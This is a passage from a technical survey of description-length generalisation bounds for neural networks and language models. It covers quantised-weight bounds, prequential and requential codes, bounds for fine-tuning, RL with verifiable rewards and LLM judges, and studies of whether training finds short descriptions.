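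The worst loss of the smoothed model is $\ln V + \ln\frac1\alpha$ nats. Multiplying this by $C$ gives the random-guess term, $C\ln V$, plus $C\ln\frac1\alpha$. Mixing in the uniform guess also adds at most $\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$ to the training loss. The sum $C\ln\frac1\alpha + \ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$ is smallest at $\alpha = C/(1+C)$, where it is at most $\sqrt{2C}$, the smoothing term. The last term, the quantisation gap, is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights.

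Finzi and colleagues give a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight. Then $C = 3\ln 2/20 = 0.104$. They take both $\Sigma$ and the quantisation gap to be about 0.1.

| Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Random guess, $C\ln V$ | 1.12 |
| Smoothing, $\sqrt{2C}$ | 0.46 |
| Quantisation gap | 0.10 |
| Loss variation, $\Sigma\sqrt C$ | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.71 |

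Rounding $C$ up to 1/9 gives a gap of about 1.8 nats between the training loss and the bound, compared with about 3.1 nats from Azuma's inequality. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound is a little under 4 nats, while assigning every token equal probability has a loss of 10.8 nats.

This is a strong result for a code that only lists the rounded weights. But the guarantee applies to the model with smoothed probabilities, which would be impractical for generating text. The best $\alpha$ here is about 9%, so about one in every eleven of its tokens would be completely random.

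Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, using checkpoints saved after each model had seen about 20 tokens per weight and rounding the weights to 4 bits. The bound and the training loss both improved with model size, but most of the bound on the gap did not. With fixed numbers of bits and tokens per weight, $C$ stays the same, so the random-guess and smoothing terms total about 2.0 nats for every model. The loss variation followed the curve $0.27 + 8337\,N^{-0.54}$. By this formula, the loss-variation term falls from about 0.28 nats at 70 million weights to about 0.12 at 6.9 billion. The quantisation gap also shrank, but both terms were only fractions of a nat.

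Finzi and colleagues left their largest model, with 12 billion weights, out of these results because its quantisation failed. They suggest that the cause may be a fall in the learning rate, since this was the only checkpoint from the end of a training run. That may be right, but the model is still an exception to the pattern that larger models are easier to quantise, which is part of the reason the bound is supposed to improve with scale.

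A bigger improvement would require larger models to need fewer bits per weight. Going from 4 bits to 2 would halve the random-guess term. Finzi and colleagues cite work with better quantisation methods in which larger models do tolerate coarser weights. They also show that the harm from rounding can shrink as the model grows if the loss is sensitive to changes in relatively few directions in weight space, which could explain this tolerance. Their measurements on Pythia mostly fit this condition, but they don't know why it holds. Their alternative estimate, which codes the training run instead of the weights, also suggests that the description grows more slowly than the data.

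### Coding only the change

Fine-tuning is much easier to bound. The pretrained model was fixed before anyone drew the fine-tuning data, so the message only has to encode the changes to that model, as with the CIFAR-10 code that started from ImageNet weights.

In an early test, Lotfi and colleagues used their compressed training method to teach GPT-2 two yes-or-no tasks. When they started from the pretrained model, the bounds on the error were 35.3% for recognising duplicate questions and 38.9% for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Starting from random weights gave vacuous bounds of 71.7% and 53.4%. The 38.9% bound is still worse than the error from always answering "yes", which is about 30% because about 70% of the sentences in that task are grammatical.

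*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of a language model when the only change is to its prompt, which an algorithm searches for while the weights stay fixed. If all tokens are equally likely under the prior, a 50-token prompt takes about 780 bits to encode. That is far too many for a useful bound from a hundred examples, so the prior has to give plausible prompts higher probability.

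### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) computes bounds for this kind of training with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights.

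The model samples its tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Zhu and colleagues use a standard method to separate this randomness from the model. Before generation starts, they draw a random number for every possible token at every position. At each position, they add these numbers to the model's scores and take the token with the highest total. If the numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The prompt, the random numbers and the weights then determine the answer, so the Occam argument applies. With 64 answers per prompt, the square-root term grows by only an eighth.

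To keep the description short, they trained two models. The first, the teacher, learned by reinforcement with a fairly large update to its weights. The second, the student, learned to imitate the teacher but could adjust only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total. They then rounded each number to one of five values. The bound counts only the student's update, so the teacher can be as complicated as necessary. The last column shows the difference between the student's measured accuracy and the guaranteed accuracy, worked out from their formula at 95% confidence:

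| Task | Training prompts | Description of the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.4 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

About 2.2 points of each difference come from Zhu and colleagues' use of a sample of 4,096 prompts to measure accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the measured accuracy of the original Qwen model, so the improvement from training carries over to new problems of the same kind. Some of that improvement may come from formatting answers correctly, since the general-knowledge and database tasks give no credit for answers without the required markers.

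The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small update with reinforcement learning, without a teacher, the bounds were 15% lower on average. A standard LoRA update to the same model gave vacuous bounds on every task.

### Language models as judges

Companies also use language models as judges, to check whether other models' answers are safe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned five judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on four datasets of labelled answers. Their most compact method trains as little as one number per layer and rounds it to 2 bits. For a judge with 32 layers, these numbers take 64 bits and one shared scale takes 16, for a total of 80 bits before some small overheads.

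The results for this method on the largest and smallest datasets were:

| | BeaverTails | Egida |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 300,567 | 792 |
| Bound on error | 16.9–22.6% | 36.0–39.5% |
| Measured test error | 16.2–21.3% | 14.3–20.4% |
| Test error with standard LoRA | 14.0–14.6% | 8.7–11.2% |

The BeaverTails bounds are within about two percentage points of the measured errors. Standard LoRA produced more accurate judges, but its updates took 0.8 to 28 million bits to encode on BeaverTails, and its bounds were vacuous on every dataset. The length of the update affected the bound more than the size of the judge did.

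Someone who only wants a guarantee may do better with a held-out set. Lamb and colleagues found that setting aside about 10% of the examples gave better bounds than theirs on the two smallest datasets, and that about 1% was enough on the next largest. On Egida, 10% is only 79 examples. If a judge got 12 of them wrong, the binary-KL form would limit its error to about 27%, compared with 36% for the best description-length bound. The compressed update, however, allows every example to be used for both training and the guarantee.

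Almost all the information a judge uses to recognise unsafe answers is in the pretrained model, which the bound treats as given. Treating it as given is valid only if the pretrained model doesn't depend on the fine-tuning examples. BeaverTails has been public since 2023, and many of the problems that Zhu and colleagues used were online well before Qwen3.5 was released in February 2026. If a model's developers included those examples in its pretraining data, the code was not fixed before the data were drawn, and the proof doesn't apply. Qwen's developers have not published their pretraining data, so outsiders can't rule this out.

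## Coding the training run instead of the weights

A code that lists a network's weights gets longer with every weight, however little the network has learned. Such a code uses billions of bits for an untrained network with a billion weights, even though a short program and a random seed would recreate the network exactly. The program and seed also recreate the trained network if the receiver has the training data, because training always gives the same result from the same seed and data. We can therefore describe a trained network by describing its training data, along with the program and seed.

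### The prequential code

Before any data arrive, the sender and the receiver agree on an architecture, its starting weights, a training procedure and a random seed. They then repeat three steps:

1. The sender encodes the next batch of data with the probabilities that the current network gives it.
2. The receiver, who has an identical network, decodes the batch.
3. Both train their networks on the batch in exactly the same way, so the two copies stay identical.

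At the end the receiver has all the data and the trained network, although the sender never transmitted a weight. If $p_t$ is the network after $t$ batches and $x_{t+1}$ is the next batch, the length of the message is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} -\log_2 p_t(x_{t+1}).$$

Each term is the network's loss on a batch it has not yet trained on. The total is the area under the curve when this loss is plotted against the amount of data seen. The number of weights does not appear in the formula.

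For example, a simple learner might predict yes-or-no labels by giving "yes" a probability of $\frac{j+1}{k+2}$ after seeing $k$ labels, $j$ of them "yes". If the first seven labels are all "yes", it gives them probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8. The first label takes 1 bit to encode and the seventh only 0.19. The probabilities multiply to 1/8, so the whole message takes 3 bits, compared with 7 for a plain list.

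Blier and Ollivier applied this code to image labels. The receiver already had the images and needed only the labels. For CIFAR-10, they sent the first 10 labels as a plain list, trained a network on those to encode the next 10, retrained it on all 20 to encode the next 20, and kept doubling. These are the lengths in bits:

| Code for the labels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 199,000 | 166,000 |
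| Variational code | 22,000–24,000 | 89,000 |
| Prequential code | 4,100 | 45,300 |
| Prequential code with switching | 4,050 | 34,600 |

The prequential message for CIFAR-10 is about 5.5 KB, while the shortest message that Lotfi and colleagues later found with compressed weights was 8.6 KB. The receiver of the prequential message also ends up with a better network, which has a test accuracy of 93.3%. In 2018 the prequential result was good evidence that a network with very many weights can predict well and still compress its training labels.

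Much of the message comes from the early batches, when a large network has too few examples to learn from. The best CIFAR-10 network needed about 5,000 labels before its running total of bits fell below that of the plain list. Switching reduces this problem by letting the sender choose the best of several models for each batch. Stating these choices takes a negligible number of bits, and switching saved about 11,000 bits on CIFAR-10.

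The Occam bound doesn't apply to this code, because the receiver needs the training images to rebuild the network, so the code isn't fixed in advance. If the bound did apply and the network made no training errors, the binary-KL form would limit its error to about 47% for a code length of 45,300 bits.

A language model doesn't have this problem, because the text supplies both the inputs and the answers. The message contains everything the receiver needs, so it is a valid description of the model. With 20 training tokens per weight and an average loss of 3 nats per token, the message takes about 87 bits per weight, which makes it nearly three times as long as a list of the weights at 32 bits each.

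### Subtracting the final loss

Most of those bits record things that no model could have predicted, such as which of several suitable words a writer chose. To correct for this, people often subtract the number of bits needed to send the same data with the final network. This leaves the area between the loss curve and a flat line at the final loss. Blier and Ollivier suggested interpreting this area as the information that the trained weights contain about the data.

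In the small example, the final predictor gives "yes" a probability of 8/9. Sending the seven labels with that predictor takes 1.19 bits. Subtracting this from the 3-bit total leaves 1.81 bits for the predictor itself.

However, the difference is not the length of any code for the predictor. After seven labels there are eight predictors, one for each number of "yes" labels from zero to seven, and the subtraction gives each of them between 1.2 and 1.8 bits. A prefix-free code with eight codewords must have at least one codeword of 3 bits or more, because Kraft's inequality requires the values of $2^{-\text{length}}$ to add up to at most 1, and here they add up to about 3.

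*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* used the subtraction to estimate how much information the Pythia language models contain. The argument starts from a fact about Kolmogorov complexity. For a model $h$ and data $X$, up to small terms,

$$K(h) = K(X, h) - K(X \mid h).$$

The prequential code gives an upper limit on $K(X,h)$, the length of the shortest program that produces both the data and the model. To get an upper limit on $K(h)$, we would also need a lower limit on $K(X \mid h)$, the length of the shortest program that produces the data given the model. The final loss gives only an upper limit on $K(X \mid h)$, because another program might use the model to encode the data in fewer bits. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as an estimate.

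The estimate grows more slowly than the amount of data because of the shape of the loss curve. By the Chinchilla scaling law, a model with $N$ weights has a loss of about $E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$ after $D$ tokens. The first two terms are the same throughout training, so the subtraction cancels them. The last term leaves approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, B\, D^{1-\beta}.$$

With a published value of 0.37 for $\beta$, this grows like $D^{0.63}$. In compute-optimal training $D$ is proportional to $N$, so the information per weight should fall as models grow. A fit to the Pythia loss curves gave a similar result, $6\times10^5\,N^{0.5\pm0.1}$.

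On this curve, a model with a billion weights contains about 19 bits per weight, compared with the 4 bits that quantisation uses. The curve reaches 4 bits per weight at about 22 billion weights, but the largest Pythia model has 12 billion. Finzi and colleagues therefore got worse bounds from the subtraction than from quantisation for the models they tested, though the bounds improved with size. They add that the argument does not explain why the information is low, since it takes the shape of the loss curve as given.

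### Memorised bits

The subtraction also counts information that is useless on new data. When a network memorises random labels, its final training loss is close to zero, so the subtraction removes almost nothing. For such a network trained on CIFAR-10, the result is at least about 166,000 bits, none of which help with new images.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final test loss instead. Their aim was to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. For $n$ training examples, the excess description length is

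$$\mathrm{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n \times \text{test loss}.$$

If the labels are random and the network's predictions stay close to chance, the two terms are about equal, so the excess is about zero. The excess can be negative if memorisation makes the network confidently wrong on new inputs. Because the calculation needs a test set, it can't predict test performance from the training run alone.

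Write $R$ for the prequential regret, which is the version that subtracts the final training loss. The two quantities are related by

$$\frac{R}{n} = \frac{\mathrm{EDL}}{n} + (\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}).$$

The regret per example therefore has the generalisation gap in loss as one of its two parts.

### A strong correlation and a vacuous bound

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the regret of 540 networks trained on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks varied in depth, weight decay and batch size. Among those with a training accuracy above 85%, regret per example had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, both in loss and in classification error. The best of six earlier information measures had correlations of 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for classification error. In a test with 99 networks on CIFAR-100, the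 correlations for regret were again above 0.9.

Some of this agreement holds by definition, because the gap in loss is one of the two parts of the regret. The regret also contains something close to a validation loss. The blocks of data grow geometrically, so the last block has roughly 1,800 images, and the network that encodes it has trained on all the earlier blocks. Its loss on that block is therefore a good estimate of its test loss. The regret may be useful for predicting the gap without setting data aside, but the correlation is weak evidence that short descriptions cause good generalisation.

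The theory has more serious problems. Yang and colleagues conclude in their first theorem that the expected regret is at least the information that the trained weights contain about the training labels. They assume that the network gives every possible list of training labels at least as much probability as the list really has, given the inputs and the trained weights. But for any fixed weights, both sets of probabilities add up to 1 over all lists, so the assumption holds only if they are identical, which is extremely unlikely for a real network. The conclusion might still be true in some cases, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

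The bound on test error uses the framework in *PAC-MDL Bounds* (Blum and Langford, 2003), which counts the bits needed to send labels to a receiver who has the unlabelled inputs. The framework randomly splits $m+n$ examples into $m$ for training and $n$ for testing. The code can depend on all the inputs, but not on which of them are in the training set. The receiver needs to know which inputs are in the training set to rebuild a network from its training run, so Yang and colleagues include the split in the description. This takes $\log_2\binom{m+n}{m}$ bits, or about 39,000 for 50,000 training and 10,000 test images.

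A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that these bits make the bound vacuous. Suppose a network makes $a$ training errors and $b$ test errors. Let $\mathrm{Bucket}(m,n,a,b)$ be the probability that a random split of the pool would put at least $b$ of these $a+b$ errors in the test set. The theorem rules out $b$ test errors only if this probability is below a threshold, which is $\delta/2$ times $2^{-\text{length}}$. If the network gets every test example wrong, then $b = n$ and

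$$\mathrm{Bucket}(m,n,a,n) = \frac{\binom{m}{a}}{\binom{m+n}{a+n}} = \frac{\binom{n+a}{a}}{\binom{m+n}{m}} \ge \frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}.$$

Stating the split alone lowers the threshold below the right-hand side, so the theorem can never rule out a test error of 100%, even if the regret is zero. This is because once a description identifies the training set, a few more words can specify a predictor that is right on those examples and wrong on all the others. The version of the bound for randomised training includes the same term and is also vacuous.

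### Requential coding

A useful bound needs a real code that doesn't spend bits on the unpredictable details of the data. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found one for models that generate data, such as language models. They train two models. The teacher learns from real data in the usual way, and the student, which is the model they encode, learns only from text that it generates itself. Each training step has three parts:

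1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce.
2. The sender picks one candidate with the teacher's help and transmits its number. The selection rule ensures that the chosen batch has the same probability distribution as a batch generated by the teacher.
3. The receiver regenerates that candidate, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

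The simplest selection rule is rejection sampling. The sender goes through the candidates in order and accepts each one with a probability proportional to the teacher's probability for it divided by the student's. If the two models assign the same probabilities, the sender can always take the first candidate, and the message is very short. The more their probabilities differ, the further down the list the sender has to go.

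With a better selection rule, the expected number of bits for step $t$ is at most

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t) + 2\log_2\!\big(1 + \mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)\big) + 5.21,$$

where $Q_t$ is the teacher's distribution over batches, $P_t$ is the student's, and the divergence is in bits.

For example, suppose each token is 0 or 1. The student assigns both a probability of 1/2, while the teacher assigns 1 a probability of 3/4. Sending a particular batch of a million tokens from the teacher takes a million bits if we encode it with the student's probabilities, as a prequential code would, and about 811,000 bits with a code built for the teacher. The divergence is only about 189,000 bits, and the other two terms add about 40 bits. The saving is possible because we can send any typical batch from the teacher, much as the bits-back argument lets us send any of several equally good hypotheses.

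The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data, so the messages completely describe the student. Their length depends on how far the teacher diverges from the student at each step, added up over the whole run, and not directly on the number of weights or how unpredictable the data are. Qiu and colleagues start both models from the same weights, so the divergence is zero at first. They shorten the code further by averaging the teacher's recent weights. They also occasionally reset the teacher to a copy of the student and retrain it on real data until it recovers its previous loss, while the student stays unchanged. This usually gives a teacher that is just as good but closer to the student.

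### Shorter codes for larger models

Qiu and colleagues first compared the codes on models with 100 million weights trained on text or images. Per token, the requential code was ten to a hundred times shorter than the prequential code. It was also much shorter than the estimate from the subtraction, so that estimate can be too high as well as too low.

With 20 tokens per weight, the code took about 1 bit per weight, and less as the models grew. In the bound for compute-optimal language models with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, going from 4 bits per weight to 1 reduces the random-guess term from 1.50 to 0.38 nats and the smoothing term from 0.53 to 0.26. The requential bounds were better than those from an idealised 4-bit quantisation, which was assumed not to harm the model, and they improved with model size. For models predicting single characters on one dataset of web text, the limit on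 the gap fell to 0.26 nats at 247 million weights. For comparison, guessing evenly among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.56 nats.

The bounds also improved with size when the amount of data stayed fixed. With two billion characters of the same text, the bound on the loss fell from 1.51 nats for a model with 1.7 million weights to 1.38 nats for the one with 247 million. Bounds based on a fixed number of bits per weight tend to get worse with size, as the LLaMA 2 bounds did. Larger models also had shorter descriptions than smaller ones that reached the same loss, because they learned more from each token and needed fewer steps. This is the strongest evidence so far that a network with more weights need not learn something more complicated.

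But the comparison isn't entirely fair to small models. Decoding a large model takes more computation, and some of its advantage may come from that. Qiu and colleagues think using a large model to encode a small model's training data might shorten the small model's description too.

They also compared models trained on different kinds of data. The requential codes were very short for models trained on random strings or simple repeating strings, longer for those trained on images, and longest for those trained on text. The prequential codes for the random strings, images and text were similar in length, because unpredictable data need many bits even when there is nothing to learn.

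### What the code leaves out

When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the description got longer. The bound was best after about one pass through the data. This matches the expectation that repetition eventually causes overfitting, but it doesn't show that the test loss is best at the same point. A requential code can only get longer as training continues. If the model learns something and later forgets it, the code still includes the bits that described it, so the bound can get worse while the model improves.

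The bound covers the student, which is a compressed copy of an ordinary network, and not the teacher that learned from real data, although the two had similar losses. Like other token-level bounds, it also applies only to a smoothed model and doesn't cover entirely new text.

Nobody can produce the full message in practice, because the number of candidates the sender has to examine grows like 2 to the power of the divergence. At 1 bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, the average divergence is 0.05 bits per token. That is about 26,000 bits for a batch of half a million tokens, so the sender would need around $2^{26{,}000}$ candidates. Splitting the batch into blocks of 200 tokens reduces this to about a thousand candidates per block. But each block then needs about 12 bits on top of its 10, which more than doubles the description, and encoding still takes nearly 700 times as much computation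 as ordinary training.

Decoding takes about as long as training the student. Researchers can measure the code length by drawing each batch directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as an ordinary training run. For a model with 100 million weights, Qiu and colleagues estimated a 99% probability that the actual message length would be within 1% of its expected value. An Occam bound requires only that a short codeword exists, so the guarantee holds even if no one can find it.

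## Does training look for short descriptions?

Qiu and colleagues' requential codes show that training can produce networks with short descriptions, but they don't explain why. The Occam bound can't explain this either, because it holds for every training algorithm.

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, proved what would follow if training always returned the shortest network that fits the data. Their data come from programs in a small language with loops, if statements and simple arithmetic. One program tests whether a number is prime by multiplying pairs of numbers and checking whether any product equals it. They showed how to turn any of these programs into a ReLU network that gives the same answers for every input up to a chosen limit $N$. Each loop becomes a block of repeated layers. Their description language has a symbol for repetition,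 so the description stays short even when the network is very large.

Suppose someone draws $n$ whole numbers at random from 1 to $N$ and labels each one as prime or not. The shortest network that gets all the labels right then has an average error of at most

$$\frac{C\ln N}{n}$$

on new numbers from the same range, where $C$ doesn't depend on $N$ or $n$. This is essentially the zero-error form of the Occam bound with one extra step. The network built from the prime-testing program fits the data, so the shortest network that fits can't have a longer description than that one. The learner doesn't need to know that the program exists.

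About one number in $\ln N$ is prime, so always answering "not prime" already has an error of about $1/\ln N$. The guarantee beats this only when $n$ is well above $(\ln N)^2$, and the constant is large. For numbers up to a million, the program's length and number of variables give an error limit of about 3 million divided by $n$, even if the formula's remaining unstated constant is only 1. The bound is therefore vacuous for any sample smaller than 3 million, and the range contains only a million numbers. With the same constant, about 11 billion examples would be enough to beat "not prime" for numbers of up to a hundred digits, which is a tiny fraction of that range.

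The network in the proof is also unlike anything people train. Its nested loops repeat their layers so often that for $N = 1{,}000$ it has over a trillion layers. The only guaranteed way Chatterjee and Sudijono know to find the shortest network is brute-force search, and their theorem doesn't cover gradient-based training.

### Training in proportion to volume

In the random-weight experiments, simple functions took up far more of the weight space than complicated ones, which is one reason to expect ordinary training to find short descriptions. Under the volume hypothesis, training picks among the functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to the volume of weight space they occupy, so it favours functions with short descriptions in the architecture's own code. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) explains that, on this view, the architecture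 makes simple functions abundant and the optimiser only has to choose fairly evenly among low-loss weights.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on a small network learning a yes-or-no function. They trained it repeatedly with two variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Training produced each function about as often as they estimated random sampling of weights that fit the data would. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) reports a strong correlation between SGD and random-sampling probabilities across a range of architectures and datasets, with smaller differences that depend on the training settings. Both comparisons are approximate because they rely on Gaussian-process estimates of the random-sampling probabilities.

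In theory the match can't be exact. Adding the right kind of noise to gradient descent would make it sample weights in the correct proportions, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary SGD has the same problem and also gets the proportions wrong at small scales.

A more direct test, known as "guess and check", draws random weights until a network fits the training set, without using gradients. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compares such networks with ones trained by SGD and finds that SGD itself biases training towards larger margins, where a margin is the amount by which the correct class outscores the others. Making the networks wider did not make the randomly sampled ones worse, but it clearly improved the ones trained by SGD.

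The size of the training set may explain some of the disagreement. In experiments with three architectures and two datasets, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) finds that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. This suggests that the optimiser's bias towards certain solutions matters most when data are scarce.

### Small weights and short programs

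A preference for large margins is closely related to a preference for small weights. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so finding the largest margin for weights of a given size is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that achieve a given margin. Weight decay explicitly penalises the squared size of the weights. But a small weight doesn't necessarily have a short description, because it can take many digits to write down.

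Musat (2026), in *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that small weights and short descriptions nearly coincide under certain conditions. The theorem is about looped networks, in which one block of layers acts repeatedly on its own output, starting from all zeros, until a special unit signals a stop. Along the way the network emits a string of bits. Each weight has to be a multiple of a fixed step and can't exceed a fixed maximum. If $W$ is the smallest number of non-zero weights in any such network that outputs the string $s$, then

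$$W - c \;\le\; K(s) \;\le\; c'\,W\log_2 W + c',$$

where $K(s)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity and the constants don't depend on $s$.

The left-hand inequality comes from a fixed network that simulates a universal computer. Loading a program into it takes one extra weight per bit, positive for 1 and negative for 0. The right-hand inequality comes from listing the position and value of every non-zero weight. If the weights can only be $-1$, 0 or 1, and the smallest network has 1,000 non-zero weights, each takes about 33 bits to list. Apart from the constants, the complexity of the string is then between 1,000 and 33,000 bits. Musat shows that the logarithm is unavoidable, because a network can store information in the positions of its weights.

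With weights of $-1$, 0 and 1, the sum of squares that weight decay penalises is exactly the number of non-zero weights. At higher precision, the sum's connection to description length is much looser. A non-zero 8-bit integer weight can add anything from 1 to 16,129 to the sum, and a 16-bit one can add over a billion. The theorem's constants include these factors. With unlimited precision the connection disappears, since the digits of a single small number can hold any amount of information.

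Musat concludes that weight decay amounts to a prior close to Solomonoff's, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The result concerns the penalty, and Musat acknowledges that it doesn't describe what gradient descent finds. The networks in the theorem also print one fixed string instead of responding to inputs, and Musat reports no experiments. So the theorem gives a reason why the smallest-norm solution might be simple, in a setting quite far from ordinary training, but doesn't establish whether training gets near that solution.

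### Is gradient noise necessary?

Many researchers think that the randomness of SGD's batches steers training towards solutions that generalise. Lotfi and colleagues checked whether their compression bounds depend on this randomness by also training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. These are the best bounds on the error:

| Dataset and network | Stochastic training | Full-batch training |
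|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 11.55% | 11.20% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 first trained on house numbers | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.68% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 58.2% | 61.4% |

When Lotfi and colleagues repeated their bound calculations, the results for networks trained from scratch varied by about half a percentage point, so the differences for LeNet-5 and ResNet-18 mean little. The small convolutional network, however, did about three points better with stochastic training. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that SGD's biases may be helpful but aren't necessary for understanding why networks generalise.

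In the full-batch runs that started from scratch, the strongest weight decay tested gave the worst bound for all three networks. This is consistent with Musat's theorem, but it is a reason not to assume that more weight decay means a shorter description in practice.

The comparison has a serious weakness, however, because all of these networks trained in a random subspace, where only a limited list of numbers could change. This restriction kept the descriptions short with or without gradient noise. The results show that networks can fit data under the restriction without the noise, but not that unrestricted training would find a compressible network.

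### Complexity that rises and then falls

Some small networks fit their training set early, do badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly generalise. This delayed generalisation, called grokking, lets researchers check whether the description gets shorter when the network starts to generalise.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with one or two layers on arithmetic modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the 12,769 equations in each task. To measure a network's complexity, they replaced its weight matrices with products of smaller ones where that saved space, rounded the numbers and compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. They searched for the smallest file that kept the network's loss within a fixed tolerance of the original. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those bzip2 produced from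 the raw weights.

In the networks that generalised, complexity rose while they memorised the training equations and fell as they began to solve new ones. Networks trained without regularisation also became complex as they memorised, but stayed complex and never generalised. This is the clearest evidence that training can shorten a network's description after the training error has reached zero.

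Regularisation seems essential here. DeMoss and colleagues used strong weight decay. Their own method, which gave the shortest descriptions, also added noise to the weights and penalised matrices that smaller ones could not approximate well. They found that weight decay alone doesn't guarantee low complexity, because a network can keep its weights small and still store detail in their finer digits. Musat's theorem rules this out by fixing the precision of the weights.

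The pattern also depends on how good the compression is. When DeMoss and colleagues only rounded the weights, without replacing any matrices, they could no longer see the rise and fall in complexity for networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. With bzip2 alone, the complexity would look almost constant on the same scale.

Even the shortest descriptions were too long to give a non-vacuous bound. For a task with about 2,550 training equations, listing the answers takes only about 17,400 bits, so the bound is non-vacuous only if a network that fits them all has a shorter description than that. The complexity fell at the right time, but not far enough for the Occam bound to explain the generalisation.

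### Starting from a perfect network

If short descriptions explain generalisation, training could minimise description length directly. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether such an objective would at least preserve a perfect solution. The tasks were to predict the next symbol in strings from six formal languages, such as correctly matched parentheses. For each language, they started from a small recurrent network whose predictions matched the true probabilities.

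Their code writes each weight as a fraction. A weight of 0.1 is 1/10 and has a short description, while the smaller weight 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 and has a longer one. Gradient descent can't minimise this kind of length, so they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones with the best scores. They compared MDL with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1), a penalty on their squares (L2), and no penalty except a cap on the network's description length. The table shows how far the final network's test loss was above the best possible:

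| Language | No penalty | L1 | L2 | MDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a and b | 13.0% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| Equal runs of a, b and c | 0.6% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Matched parentheses | 15.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 12.5% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 2.0% |
| Nested sums | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% | −0.4% |
| Toy English | 39.4% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 2.0% |

(The negative value is possible because the test set leaves out strings above a certain length.)

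MDL was best or tied for best on every task, but it didn't always keep the perfect network. For parentheses and brackets, it replaced the perfect network with one that took 252 fewer bits to describe but needed about 9 more bits to encode the training data. This is correct under MDL because the total is shorter, even though the test loss was 2% higher. The toy English network had a worse flaw, giving zero probability to something that can occur in the language. When the genetic algorithm could change only the weights and biases, MDL stayed within 0.8% of the best possible loss on all six tasks.

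Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent starting from the perfect networks for the three languages where this was possible. The test loss rose every time. Relative to the best possible loss, it rose by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points without a penalty and by more, up to 4.2 points, with the standard L1 or L2 penalties.

The description lengths grew by a factor of 20 or more, but this is less informative than it seems, because a tiny gradient step can turn a weight of 1/10 into a fraction with a long numerator and denominator while hardly changing the network's predictions. A code that rounded the weights first might give a much smaller increase.

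### When the optimiser misses the short solution

Keeping a perfect solution is easier than finding one. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, studied both problems in transformers. They call a description-length objective asymptotically optimal if, as the transformer's time and memory grow, its minimum comes within a constant of

$$\min_f \big[K(f) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; f)\big],$$

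where $f$ ranges over all computable models, $X$ is the list of inputs and $Y$ the list of labels. No other two-part code can then beat it by more than a constant, whatever the data. To prove that such objectives exist, they constructed transformers in which most of the weights act as an interpreter and a list of extra input tokens holds a program.

They also found an asymptotically optimal objective that gradient descent can handle, a variational code whose prior has several Gaussian peaks. Many weights share this prior, so weights that cluster around a few values take few bits to encode. They tested the objective on parity (whether the input has an odd number of 1s), starting some runs from random weights and one from a solution they wrote as a program and compiled into weights.

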